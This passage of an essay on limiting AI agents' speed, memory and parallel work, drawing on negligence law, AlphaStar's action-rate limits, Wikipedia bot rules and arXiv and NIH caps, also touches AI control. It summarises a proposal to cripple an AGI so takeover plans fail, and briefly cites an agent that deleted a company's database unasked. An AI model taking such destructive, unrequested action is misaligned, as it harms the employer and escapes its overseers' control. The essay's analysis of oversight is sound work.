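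The objection is correct for decisions where the answer can be checked, mistakes are easy to reverse, and the agent has done better than people in a fair test. For those decisions, the employer should drop the requirement and check a sample afterwards.

The case against human review is weaker where some mistakes do much more harm than others. Average accuracy gives every error the same weight, but wrongly blocking a merge only leaves a duplicate that can be fixed later, while wrongly allowing one may permanently mix up two people's payments. Suppose that people reviewing an agent did about as well as the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study, who correctly overruled the AI 31 times and ended up wrong 67 times when it was right. If reviewers can only block an action, not replace it, then review is worthwhile whenever a wrong action does more than about 2.2 times (67/31) as much harm as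 a needless block. A wrong merge easily does that much harm, but a misspelt street name probably doesn't.

The threshold will rise as agents improve. If CORA had made half as many errors and the physicians had treated its advice the same way, they would have had half as many errors to catch, and the figure would have been above 4. An employer therefore has to repeat the comparison whenever it changes the model, and should expect fewer actions to need a person as agents improve.

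Some decisions will probably stay on the list for a different reason. Whether to merge at 7 points or 8, or to keep a divorced customer's old surname on file, depends on what the office owes its customers, and no test set contains the right answer. An agent may well give good advice on these questions, but if a customer complains, someone at the office has to be able to explain the decision and change it. A clerk who never considered the case can't do either very well.

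## Choosing one reference human, separate limits or no human reference

An employer that has timed its clerks still has to set a rule for the agent. It could hold the agent to what one imagined clerk could do, set a separate limit for each ability, or ignore human abilities and start from how much of the agent's work other people can handle. The resulting limits can differ widely. A clerk corrects about 480 records by hand in an eight-hour day, while the limits based on the clerk's time for checking were 1,200 and 12,000.

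### One reference human

The simplest rule is that the agent may do only what a careful clerk with named tools could do, and must take as much care as that clerk would. Everyone in the office can picture such a person, so a manager can apply the rule without measuring anything. The rule also covers unforeseen situations. For example, a careful clerk wouldn't delete a company's database without being asked, as the agent at PocketOS did.

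Basing the limits on a single person also keeps the abilities in realistic proportion. Suppose the employer sets five separate limits, each at a level that one clerk in ten can reach. If the abilities were unrelated, only one clerk in 100,000 could reach all five. They are probably related, so the true share would be higher, but the agent would still be unlike any colleague its overseers had worked with.

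Averaging each ability across the office doesn't solve this. In 1952 Gilbert Daniels, a researcher for the US Air Force, compared 4,063 airmen on ten body measurements, such as height and sleeve length, and none was close to average on all ten. An employer who wants proportions found in a real person should copy one clerk's figures instead.

Courts have used a standard of this kind for almost two centuries. In negligence law, which decides when people must pay for harm they caused carelessly, a court asks what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. In *Vaughan v Menlove*, an English case of 1837, a man had built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages and ignored repeated warnings that it might catch fire. It caught fire and burned the cottages down. His lawyers argued that he had followed his own best judgement and shouldn't suffer for not being very intelligent.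 The judges held him to the care of an ordinary prudent person, because a standard that varied with each defendant's intelligence would be too vague to apply.

However, most US courts adjust the reasonable person standard for some differences in ability but not others.

| Defendant | Whom the court compares them with |
|---|---|
| Adult with a physical disability, such as blindness | A reasonable person with the same disability |
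| Adult with a mental disability | A reasonable person without it |
| Child | A reasonably careful child of the same age, unless the child was doing something normally left to adults, such as driving |
| Surgeon or other professional | A competent member of the profession |

Two of the reasons courts and legal scholars give for treating physical and mental disability differently matter here. First, a court can usually confirm that someone is blind, but has more trouble working out how far a mental disability affected a particular decision. Second, somebody has to bear the loss, and it may seem fairer to place it on the person who caused the harm than on the person who suffered it. Some scholars reject the rule because this is harsh on defendants who could not have done better.

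Courts have also had to decide which tools a reasonable person has. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the coast of New Jersey. The crews would have heard a warning on a working radio, but tug owners did not generally supply one. A US appeals court still held the owners liable, since radios were cheap and a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. An employer could reason the same way about an agent. A careful clerk with a test copy of the database would try a script on the copy first, so an agent with access to the copy should too.

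The main objection is that the reasonable person standard sets a minimum of care, while most limits on agents are maximums. Nobody is negligent merely for reacting faster or remembering more than a reasonable person would. If the employer limits the agent to what the clerk could do, the limit depends almost entirely on which tools the clerk has.

An employer can adjust a single standard to fit the case, as courts already do with the reasonable person. That works for one or two adjustments. But an employer who writes "a careful clerk, except at no more than five records a minute, and with no memory of last week's customers" has in effect written separate limits and phrased them as a description of a clerk.

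Using the clerk as the only standard would also excuse too much. If one of the 10,000 records contains a "do not merge" note, a clerk might reasonably forget it by the afternoon. An agent with the note still in its context window has a weaker excuse. The law similarly requires people with special skill or knowledge to use it.

### Separate limits

Tools relax some human limits more than others, and setting separate limits for an agent allows for this. An employer can let the agent search the national list of postcodes any number of times but hold it to five corrections a minute, a combination that no single reference clerk would give.

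Researchers who stage matches between people and game-playing programs have worked on the same problem. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes seven ways such a match can be fair or unfair, most of which have an equivalent in the clerk's office.

| Kind of fairness | What it compares | Equivalent with customer records |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What each side can perceive | The agent receives whole records as text, while the clerk reads one screen |
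| Output | The actions available, and their speed and precision | The agent writes straight to the database, while the clerk fills in a form |
| Experience | Time spent on the task | The clerk has done the job for years |
| Knowledge | Facts that others have compiled | Either can have the postcode list |
| Compute | Processing power | No good common unit |
| Psychological | Fear, tiredness and other states | The clerk is tired by four o'clock |
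| Common sense | Knowledge of the wider world | Both may know that twins share a birthday |

Canaan and colleagues wrote in 2019 that people still had a large advantage over AI in common sense. Language models have since removed much of that advantage, so even a sound list of such differences needs updating.

A match can be fair in one of these ways and unfair in another. OpenAI's program for *Dota 2* reacted about as quickly as a person, but one researcher who watched it noted that it interrupted opponents' spells in a way that seemed impossible for people. AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for *StarCraft II*, beat two professional players in private matches when it could see the whole map at once, except areas the game hides. Its developers then made it move a camera around the map as people do, and it lost a live match to one of the same players. One match is weak evidence, but it fits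 the idea that limits on perception matter as well as limits on speed.

Canaan and colleagues argue that a completely fair match would require an opponent that was essentially a flesh-and-blood human, with a human's history, and they don't conclude that researchers should equalise everything on the list. People also apply the idea of fairness selectively. Spectators admire a chess player for calculating further ahead than an opponent, but they may call the same advantage unfair in a machine.

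A serious objection to separate limits is that the list of abilities never ends. An employer who limits speed, parallelism, memory and reaction time may still overlook the agent's ability to write a convincing email in forty languages. An agent that stays within every limit can also do more than a person could, because it can work at the maximum on all of them all day. Limits that look sensible one by one can fail in combination, so the employer has to test them together.

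An office agent, however, needs limits only on whatever could do harm in its particular job, which is a much shorter list than a fair match with the clerk would require. Peter Stone and colleagues took a similar approach to football between people and robots. To preserve the essence of the game, they proposed that robots should not run much faster than people and should communicate only with sounds that people can hear. They did not propose copying every human limit, such as nervousness before a penalty. Canaan and colleagues themselves point out that a rate of action that seems unfair in a game may be extremely useful outside it.

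### Artificial stupidity

Some researchers would limit the machine itself as well as what it does. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) wanted to keep an artificial general intelligence at or below the level of an average person so that people would not lose control of it. They considered each of its resources separately.

For storage, they suggested about 10 million bits, which Alan Turing had considered a practicable amount for a machine that could pass as human in conversation. The clerk's 10,000 records contain about 500,000 words, or 3 million characters, and would take up about 24 million bits, more than twice that limit. For working memory, they proposed two or three pointers, each giving the location of one item in storage. Retrieval from storage would have to be slower than human recall, though they conceded that nobody has a clear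 figure for that.

They would slow down decisions too. The machine would take about 100 milliseconds to process a complex image, and it would take longer to decide when it had more options, as Hick's law describes in people. They decided against copying the brain's slow rhythms, typically around 10 cycles a second, because the brain does so much in parallel that a conventional computer running at that rate might be too slow to think in real time.

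The most obvious limit, a cap on operations per second, is the least reliable. By one estimate, the brain performs at most 10¹⁷ operations a second. But evolution shaped the brain for particular tasks, and its methods may be inefficient. A machine with better methods could outperform people while using fewer operations, so Trazzi and Yampolskiy concluded that such a cap is not enough by itself.

In the search for duplicate customers, a program that compares every record's phone number with every other makes 10,000 × 9,999 / 2, or about 50 million, comparisons. A program that first sorts the records by phone number needs roughly 10,000 × log₂(10,000), or 133,000, comparisons, after which any duplicates are next to each other. An employer could cut the agent's computation by 99% and still get the list just as fast if the agent switched to sorting.

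Trazzi and Yampolskiy would therefore also specify the machine's internal structure, stop it from rewriting its own code or buying computing power online, and keep logs that it could not erase. They also listed 14 human biases that might make it safer.

| Intended effect | Biases they would build in |
|---|---|
| Plans for a takeover fail | Planning fallacy |
| The machine keeps to familiar or widely shared human values | Bandwagon effect, confirmation bias, conservatism, mere-exposure effect, authority bias, system justification |
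| It prefers leaving things alone to doing harm | Omission bias, status quo bias |
| It avoids giving offence | Courtesy bias |
| It uses objects only as people normally do | Functional fixedness |
| It gathers information and thinks before acting | Information bias, processing difficulty effect |
| It behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching | Spotlight effect |

They warned that some of these biases cause irrational behaviour and that designers should use them with caution. Many could do direct harm in an office. An agent with the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a job will take, might start moving a database at 5 p.m. and leave it half moved overnight. Authority bias would make an agent more likely to obey a forged email from the chief executive. Withholding a permission is a more dependable way to stop an agent from doing something than giving it a bias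 that might discourage it.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy also accepted that a machine under such heavy constraints might not show general intelligence at all. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) classifies artificial stupidity as a substrate-dependent approach, meaning that designers tune the machine's hardware to match properties of human hardware. The more basic obstacle for most employers is that they can't tune the hardware, because they rent their agents from a company that owns it. They can cap the number of records an agent changes, and that cap holds however clever the agent's algorithm is.

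### How Wikipedia separates speed from care

English-language Wikipedia sets limits of this practical kind on bots, which are programs that edit it alongside volunteers. Its bot policy allows a bot about one edit every ten seconds for non-urgent tasks and about one every five seconds for urgent ones. Correcting 10,000 records would take about 28 hours at the slower rate and 14 at the faster. The rates mainly protect Wikipedia's servers and aren't based on how fast a person types.

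The policy treats care separately. A bot's operator needs approval for each task, and unsupervised bots generally may not make changes that depend on context, including spelling corrections, because no one can list in advance every case where an apparent misspelling is correct, as with St Albans. Exceptions are possible if the operator can show that the bot will make no false corrections, or if the volunteers accept a certain rate of them, as they have for bots that remove vandalism.

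The same policy covers people who edit like bots. Editing quickly is not an offence by itself, but anyone whose fast or large-scale editing causes "errors an attentive human would not make" has to stop, whether they used a bot or a script or edited by hand. This avoids arguments about which tools they had.

Wikipedia has in effect combined two of the choices. It sets a numerical limit on the edit rate without reference to people, and judges the quality of edits against an imagined attentive person. This is probably sensible, because we can measure a server's capacity but not an editor's care.

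### The case against comparing people with machines

Critics of the list by Fitts and colleagues would object to both a single reference human and separate human limits. The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan made the classic version of the argument in 1963. He accepted the facts in such lists but thought comparing people with machines was a mistake. A researcher who does so has to describe both in the same terms, which in practice means describing the person as a machine with a capacity and an error rate. If the description is exact enough, an engineer can build a machine that does better, so the comparison leads to replacing the person. Jordan thought people and machines were complementary, because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible.

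Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, add that automation changes the work. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) People adapt their skills and routines to a new machine, so assigning each of a fixed set of tasks to whichever does it better misses most of what happens. Dekker and Woods would instead ask how people and machines can work well together.

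Clerks who correct addresses by hand, for example, also learn which customers move often and which streets have two names. After a year of running scripts instead, they know less about customers and more about scripts. A human speed limit measured before the switch to scripts describes a job that no longer exists, and one measured afterwards describes people with different skills.

Even a careful measurement can miss part of the work. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, distinguish work as managers imagine it from work as people do it. They describe a study of anaesthetic teams who received new equipment for monitoring heart patients. Before each operation, the teams went through an elaborate routine of relabelling channels and rearranging windows to get what they came to call the "normal" screen, because otherwise they couldn't follow rapid changes in blood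 pressure. Timing only the official procedure would have missed this routine.

An agent held to a clerk's figures could have the same gap. It might correct one record a minute, with only one open at a time, and still not do what the clerk does in passing, such as telling a colleague that three customers in the same street have complained this week.

Hollnagel and Dekker go further and write that comparisons with machines have rarely favoured people, because engineers set the terms. The 1951 list is a poor example, since it favoured people on six of its 11 functions.

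De Winter and Dodou defend the list on other grounds, as a scientific theory about which jobs people hand over to machines. They argue that it does well on the usual tests of a theory because it is simple, its assumptions are plausible, and it describes what has happened in aviation, robotics and driving, where machines mostly took over the routine work. They add that the 1951 report anticipated several problems that later critics accused it of ignoring, such as pilots losing skills they no longer practise. They also consider Jordan's contrast between flexible people and consistent machines a shorter version of the list.

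Their sharpest criticism is that theories about people and machines complementing each other don't settle whether to automate a given task, and are hard to prove wrong. The same criticism applies to limits. "Make them get along together" is good advice, but a database can't enforce it, so an employer still has to enter a numerical limit.

However, De Winter and Dodou say the list explains decisions that people have already made and was not meant to guide engineers, so it can't justify a particular cap on an agent. Fitts wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into a trap by trying to make a list, and called the effort trivial and somewhat misleading.

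The critics are right that human figures leave things out and go out of date when tools change the job. The figures are still meaningful, but these problems are a reason to measure the actual job, date the result and measure again after any large change. An employer can find out in an afternoon whether a clerk can keep up with five corrections a minute, and the answer will be useful as long as the job stays roughly the same.

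### Limits based on what others can absorb

An employer persuaded by the critics can still set a numerical limit by measuring how much of the agent's output the people who have to deal with it can handle. Two institutions that receive large amounts of writing have recently set caps for this reason.

The larger change was at arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. From October 1, 2026, each person may submit at most two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that before AI, there was a fairly obvious practical limit on how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and moderators stepped in only when someone was well above it. AI tools have removed that limit. Submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap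 while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) puts the number of volunteer moderators at between 150 and 300. At about 1,345 papers a day, each would have to look at between four and nine papers every day, including weekends. Somebody has to open even the worst papers, which take only a glance to reject.

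Rejected papers count towards arXiv's cap because moderators spend time on those too, according to The Insider (2026). Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says that a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. arXiv can apply the cap without establishing whether a person or an AI wrote a paper, or how many papers a person could have written unaided.

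The early result looked disappointing. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October, the cap's first month. October has one more day than September, so the daily number barely changed, at about 1,350. It might have risen much more without the cap, but it is too early to tell. The total also does not measure whether the papers got better.

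The cap may not reduce total submissions much. If 21,000 people each submit two papers, arXiv receives 42,000 without anyone breaking the rule. A prolific group can also take turns uploading, because a paper with several authors counts only against the one who uploads it. A cap on each person stops anyone from taking far more than their share of the moderators' time, but it can't protect the moderators from a growing number of submitters. An employer with several agents has the same problem, and should cap the agents' combined output as well as each agent's.

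The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, acted a year earlier. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 NIH Announces Proposal limits for AI and Submissions*, a summary for researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, explains that NIH accepts at most six applications a year from each principal investigator (the scientist who leads a project), starting with the September 25, 2025 deadline. The cap includes renewals and resubmissions, but not training or conference grants. A separate rule excludes applications that AI has substantially written.

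The notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives as its reason that NIH had seen investigators submit large numbers of applications, some possibly written with AI, and feared that this would unfairly strain its review process. Some had used AI tools to submit more than 40 distinct applications, according to the notice. If each application needs three reviewers, 40 applications need 120 reviews and six need 18, and the investigator does hardly any of that work.

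Few investigators averaged more than six applications a year, so the NIH cap probably doesn't affect most investigators and only slightly reduces the total number of applications. Like arXiv's, it mainly limits extreme cases. That may be enough if extreme cases are the problem, as NIH suggests, but it would do little about a general rise in applications.

The main objection to these caps is that they treat good and bad work alike. A researcher with three excellent papers has to hold one back, and some prolific authors told Times Higher Education that there were good explanations for their output. An agent that makes no mistakes would likewise have to wait while a clerk checks its work and finds nothing wrong. The caps also protect only the recipient's time. An agent could produce no more than the clerk can easily check and still combine three customers' records into evidence of a divorce.

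The reply to the first complaint is that reviewers don't have the time they need to tell good work from bad. If samples of a clerk's work keep passing review, the employer can check a smaller share and let the agent do more. The second complaint has no such answer, so limits based on capacity need other limits beside them.

### Deciding in a particular case

The choice depends mostly on what the limit should protect. If it protects fairness between competing people and agents, the agent should match a person, at least in the abilities that decide who wins. If it protects customers' privacy, the employer needs a separate limit on which records the agent may combine, and the agent's speed hardly matters. If it protects a reviewer's time, the limit should start from the reviewer's capacity. For harm that nobody foresaw, the best standard is a careful clerk, because people can ask what the clerk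 would have done even when no numerical limit applies.

The choice also depends on whether anyone can measure the ability. Throughput and reaction time are easy to measure, so numerical limits on them work well and software can enforce them. Care and judgement are much harder to measure, which is probably why courts and Wikipedia's editors use an imagined person as the standard. But someone usually has to apply that standard after the event, which is too late for actions that can't be undone.

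Who should set the limit depends on who has to deal with the consequences if the agent does too much. When an employer's agent fills the employer's own database with mistakes, the employer pays for the repairs and so has good reason to choose a sensible limit. When the agent sends hundreds of applications or complaints to other organisations, those organisations have to deal with them. The employer then has little reason to be strict, so the recipients should set the limit, as arXiv and NIH did.

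Most recipients have never published a limit, because they never needed one. Suppose someone asks an agent to apply for jobs. The applicant can't find out how many applications a company's recruiters can read, but the company probably hired its recruiters on the assumption that people write applications one at a time. If a person could write five careful applications in an evening, five is a reasonable first guess at how many the agent should send, even for someone who thinks comparing people with machines is a mistake. Once enough applicants use agents, the guess will fail as arXiv's practical limit did, and recruiters will have to set a limit themselves.

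## Checking that separate limits hold together

Limits that each seem realistic for a human can still fail in combination, because an agent can operate at every limit at once. The best-documented example comes from a video game.

### AlphaStar's matches in December 2018

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds a base and raises an army to destroy the other player's base. Both play in real time and see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. Players measure their speed in actions per minute, where an action is a command such as selecting a soldier or ordering an attack.

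In December 2018, Google DeepMind's program AlphaStar played five games against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won all ten. DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), argued that the program had won through better decisions rather than speed. It averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to respond to what it observed. In internal tests, a version that had to move a camera around the map was almost as strong.

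Five days later, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure looked high because he used keyboard shortcuts that repeat a command rapidly, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) used game recordings to compare how fast AlphaStar and the human player MaNa acted. In their second game, AlphaStar was slower both on average (180 actions a minute to MaNa's 270) and in each player's busiest five seconds (a rate of 495 a minute to MaNa's 615).

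MaNa reached his peak rate of actions early, when little was happening, by switching between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. AlphaStar's peak came near the end, in the battle that probably won the game, and most of its actions there moved a unit, chose a target or used a special ability. The program seemed to save much of its limited allowance of actions for moments like this.

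| | AlphaStar | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate in game two | 180 a minute | 270 a minute (MaNa) |
| Busiest five seconds in game two | 495 a minute | 615 a minute (MaNa) |
| Usual peak in combat | Nearly 500 or more in each win over MaNa | 200 to 350 a minute |
| Accuracy | No misplaced clicks | Some misplaced clicks |
| View | The whole map, except what the game hides | One screen at a time, plus a small overview |

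The human combat rates come from 15 recordings of other professional matches. Outside combat, those players often reached 550 to 600 actions a minute for five seconds, but many of these actions needed no separate decision. When the top player Serral made 100 actions in ten seconds, about a third came from holding down a key that repeated the same order. In combat, where most actions need their own decision, people slowed down by about half. A limit of 600 actions a minute would therefore have matched a speed that people reached partly by repeating orders, and AlphaStar could have used all of those actions for separate decisions. Basing an agent's limit on a script's throughput would likewise count actions that needed no separate decision.

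Korzekwa found no clear case of a person exceeding 400 to 450 actions a minute in combat. AlphaStar averaged over 400 for five seconds on 14 occasions, and on six it kept up more than 500 for more than five seconds. One professional won a match while peaking at only 215 actions a minute in combat.

Korzekwa thinks AlphaStar probably won through speed, but that this is harder to prove than its critics assumed. He is not an expert player, and he judged by eye whether players were fighting. His software sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds, a large error in a five-second window. The fastest human stretches of combat also included orders to the player's base, which he couldn't reliably separate from combat orders.

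Although StarCraft II records every command, a careful analyst couldn't determine exactly how fast people fight. An employer with only a database log should expect rougher figures.

### The later limits

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind then tightened the limits in consultation with professional players and the game's developer. AlphaStar had to move a camera to see any part of the map in full, and each move used up an action. It could make at most 22 non-duplicate actions in five seconds. Processing delayed each action by about 110 milliseconds. The program also set in advance when it would next observe the game, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be late to detect an unexpected event.

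A limit of 22 agent actions in five seconds can't be compared directly with human action rates, because the units differ. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (October 2019) explains that one agent action can combine selecting a unit, choosing what it does and picking a target, which the game counts as up to three actions. The limit works out to 264 agent actions a minute, which looks like an ordinary human rate in combat, but it could show up as 792 a minute on the game's own counter.

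Under these limits, AlphaStar played anonymously online and ranked above 99.8% of active players. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three of the game's races. TLO, by then a member of the research team, said it felt fair and its control didn't seem superhuman. A later program, described in *SCC*, beat top professionals in a live event.

Vinyals and colleagues also compared AlphaStar's effective actions per minute with those of people playing online. The peaks here are rates that players exceeded only 0.1% of the time.

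| Race | AlphaStar's average | People's average | AlphaStar's peak | People's peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 487 | 671 |
| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 503 | 739 |
| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 655 | 1,259 |

AlphaStar was now slightly faster than people on average and had lower peaks. This is reassuring, but the figures count actions from holding down a key together with actions in a fight, so they don't show that it fought at human speed. A human maximum also makes a poor limit, because the highest rate for any person was 4,166 actions a minute, which nobody reaches by deciding on each action.

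The exact limit may have mattered less than the people arguing over it thought. Vinyals and colleagues trained simplified versions of AlphaStar under different limits and rated them by how often they won.

| Limit on actions | Rating |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the real limit | 1,419 |
| Half | 1,536 |
| The real limit | 1,540 |
| Double | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the limit on actions barely weakened the program, and loosening it made the program worse. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents allowed more actions may have perfected the fine control of units instead of learning varied strategies. The test used one map and one race, and the agents played only each other, so the results may not carry over to games against people. Still, an employer unsure of the right human figure could try half its estimate first. If the agent's work hardly suffers, the employer doesn't need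 to settle the exact figure.

### The arithmetic of five limits

Suppose an employer measures many clerks on speed, parallel work, working memory, recall and reaction time. It limits the agent to the 95th percentile of each, the level that only 5% of clerks reach or exceed. If the five abilities are unrelated, then:

- clerks within all five limits: 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, or 77%
- clerks who reach all five at once: 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003, or about 3 in 10 million

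An agent can work at all five limits at once, and the employer would have to test about 3 million clerks to find one who could match it. The first figure makes the limits look realistic because it shows only that most clerks fit within them.

Abilities usually go together to some degree. Correlation measures how closely, from 0 for unrelated abilities to 1 for abilities that rise and fall in perfect step. It can also be negative, when people who are better at one thing tend to be worse at another. If each ability follows a bell curve and every pair has the same correlation, the figures change like this:

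| Correlation between each pair | Within all five limits | Reach all five at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 0.3 per million |
| 0.3 | 81% | 230 per million |
| 0.5 | 83% | 1,600 per million |
| 1 | 95% | 50,000 per million |

Correlation barely changes the share of people within the limits, but it greatly changes the share who reach them all. An employer that checks only whether its clerks fit within the limits therefore learns almost nothing about how unusual the agent can be.

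Figures for real traits show the same effect. In *The number of exceptional people*, Gignac simulated 20 million people using published correlations between intelligence, conscientiousness and emotional stability. About 85 in a million were at least two standard deviations above average on all three, compared with 12 in a million if the traits had been unrelated. Most of the difference came from the moderate correlation (0.42) between conscientiousness and emotional stability.

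Designers of aircraft cockpits commonly planned for body measurements between the 5th and 95th percentiles and assumed that this left out 10% of pilots. *Empirical Reduction in Potential User Population* (Moroney and Smith, 1972) applied those limits to 13 measurements of 1,547 naval aviators. The limits would have excluded 10% of the men if the same ones had been extreme on every measurement, and about 75% if the measurements had been unrelated. They actually excluded 52.6%, so most of the aviators were outside the "human" range on at least one measurement.

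Combining extreme measurements can even describe someone who couldn't exist. In *Statistical Concepts in Design*, McConville and Churchill (1976) divided the body into 14 vertical segments, from the floor to the top of the head, and added up the 95th percentile for each from a survey of 1,905 women. The total was 202.2 cm, which is 19.2 cm taller than the tallest woman in the survey.

The table probably makes the agent look more human than it is, because it lists each ability as a separate test score. A clerk might type fastest in one test and keep the most forms going in another, but couldn't do both at once because both need attention. Even the rare clerk with five top scores would fall well short of an agent that reaches all five limits in the same minute.

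### The average airman

Basing the limits on one reference human doesn't avoid the problem if that person is a composite. *The "Average Man"?* (Daniels, 1952), a US Air Force study of 4,063 airmen, used a generous definition of average. A man qualified on a measurement if he was within about three-tenths of a standard deviation of the mean, which usually included the middle 25 to 30% of the group.

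Daniels then removed men one measurement at a time. Of the 4,063, 1,055 were about average height. Of those, 302 also had an average chest, and 143 of those had average sleeve length. The next six measurements left 73, 28, 12, 6, 3 and 2 men. Neither of the last two had an average crotch length, the tenth measurement.

Because body measurements are correlated, more men remained after seven measurements than if the measurements had been unrelated: six, instead of fewer than one. But no man was average on every measurement. Daniels also checked 100 further measurements of one of the last two men, and only 62 were in the middle 40% of the group.

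An employer that instead copies one real clerk's figures has to take them all from the same period of work. Combining the clerk's fastest minute on Monday with the largest number of forms they had open on Thursday makes another composite, even though both figures come from one person.

### Limiting the combination

An employer could instead limit how far the agent's whole pattern of work is from what people do. To measure this for two abilities, it first expresses each as a number of standard deviations above or below the human average. If these numbers are *a* and *b*, and the correlation between the abilities is *r*, the squared distance from the average person is:

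D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

For abilities that follow bell curves, the share of people at least that far from average is e^(−D²/2).

Take an agent at the 95th percentile of both speed and accuracy, which is 1.645 standard deviations above average on each. Separate limits at that level allow it whatever the correlation. Its distance from people depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation between speed and accuracy | D² | People at least as far from average |
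|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 16% |
| 0 | 5.4 | 7% |
| −0.5 | 10.8 | 0.4% |

Being both fast and accurate is fairly ordinary if fast people tend to be accurate, but very unusual if they tend to make mistakes. A rule that the agent must be no further from average than 99% of people would forbid this combination only in the second case.

The employer has to choose the right correlation, though. Across an office, faster clerks may also be more accurate because experienced clerks are better at both, but any one clerk probably makes more mistakes when hurrying. To judge whether a person could work like this for the next ten minutes, the employer should compare ten-minute spells of work, not each clerk's overall average.

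Distance also has weaknesses as a limit. It counts harmless differences, so an agent that is slower than any clerk and never makes a mistake could break the rule. It can also allow one extreme ability if the others are ordinary. If the abilities are unrelated, the 99% rule would let an agent of average accuracy work at a speed that only about one person in 800 reaches. So it makes more sense to keep the separate limits and use distance as an alarm that prompts someone to look at the agent's log.

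A related proposal in *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) is to measure an AI system's ability and its distance from human constraints separately, because two systems can perform equally well under very different constraints. The paper is a research plan and reports no measurements yet.

AlphaStar's training included something close to a joint limit. The program lost points whenever its choices became less like those of a version that had only learned to imitate people. Its controls still gave it some inhuman abilities, such as selecting any group of units anywhere on the map, but it didn't seem to exploit them, which Vinyals and colleagues attribute to its training on human games. The penalty also made simplified versions stronger, raising their rating from 1,020 to 1,400.

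However, imitation alone isn't enough. The version that played in December 2018 also started by learning from human games, and it still fought in bursts that no person could match.

In *Towards Human-Like RL*, Ho, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) instead penalised agents for shaking and spinning as they moved around 3D games, habits that unsettled human players. The penalties began once an agent was playing well enough. The agents kept their scores and did both much less, but they ended up shaking less than people do and spinning slightly more, so the penalties didn't reproduce the human mix of the two.

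Most employers can't retrain the agents they rent, so for them a joint limit has to be a comparison of logs.

### When one ability replaces another

Limits can also fail because an agent can often use one ability to do the work of another.

Working fast can have much the same effect as working in parallel. Suppose 20 customers are waiting in an online chat and the employer allows only one reply at a time. A clerk who needs a minute per reply gets back to each customer every 20 minutes. An agent that needs one second gets back to each every 20 seconds, and the customers could easily believe that 20 agents were working. The limit on parallel work therefore has little effect unless each reply also has a minimum time.

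Stored answers can replace reasoning. An employer might limit the agent's computing time on each record so that it leaves difficult cases to the clerk. But if the agent may work overnight and keep its results, it can settle thousands of difficult cases in advance and look up the answers the next day. Chess players do the same when they memorise openings and play the first ten moves almost without thinking. For the limit to work, the employer must also limit what the agent keeps from one day to the next.

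Reasoning can replace memory too. An agent that has deleted its note about a customer's divorce can infer the divorce again if it can still see the change of surname and the cancelled joint account.

Greater accuracy can have the same effect as greater speed. If a clerk spends one action in five making and correcting mistakes, only 80 of every 100 actions are useful. An agent that makes no mistakes gets 25% more done under the same limit on actions. The advantage was probably larger in AlphaStar's battles, where a misplaced click could lose a unit.

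People also use memory to save thinking time, but a clerk can memorise only a few hundred common corrections, while an agent can store millions.

### Speed, parallel work and time per task

Some limits constrain each other by simple arithmetic. Little's law, which takes its name from the operations researcher John Little, connects the average number of tasks in progress (*L*), the average rate at which they arrive (*λ*) and the average time each one stays open (*W*):

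L = λ × W

To see why, suppose a clerk starts the day with no open forms, handles *N* of them in *T* minutes and finishes with none open. Each form is open for *W* minutes on average, so the total is *N* × *W* form-minutes. Another way to get the same total is to count how many forms are open at each moment. The average number open is *L*, so over the whole day there are *L* × *T* form-minutes. The two totals must be equal:

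L × T = N × W, so L = (N / T) × W

*N* / *T* is *λ*, the number of forms arriving per minute. The law holds regardless of the order in which the clerk works or how regularly forms arrive.

A clerk who handles 480 forms in an eight-hour day handles an average of one a minute. The clerk has one form open on average if each stays open for one minute, and 20 if each stays open for 20 minutes, mostly waiting for a reply.

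So an employer can't set an agent's speed, number of open tasks and time per task independently. Once it has set two, the third either follows from them or has no effect.

| Most records per minute | Most open at once | Least time per record | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 minutes | 2 a minute, so the speed limit has no effect |
| 5 | 20 | 2 minutes | 5 a minute with 10 open, so the limit of 20 has no effect |
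| 5 | 10 | 2 minutes | 5 a minute with 10 open, so all three limits matter |
| 5 | 1 | None | 5 a minute, with 12 seconds for each |

In the last row, two limits that seem reasonable separately combine badly. Five corrections a minute is slow enough for a clerk to follow, and one open record at a time sounds careful. Together, they allow 12 seconds per record when the agent works at full speed, and a person needs about 13 seconds just to read one. An employer that wants every record to get two minutes has to set that as a limit, and then either accept one record every two minutes or allow more than one open record at a time.

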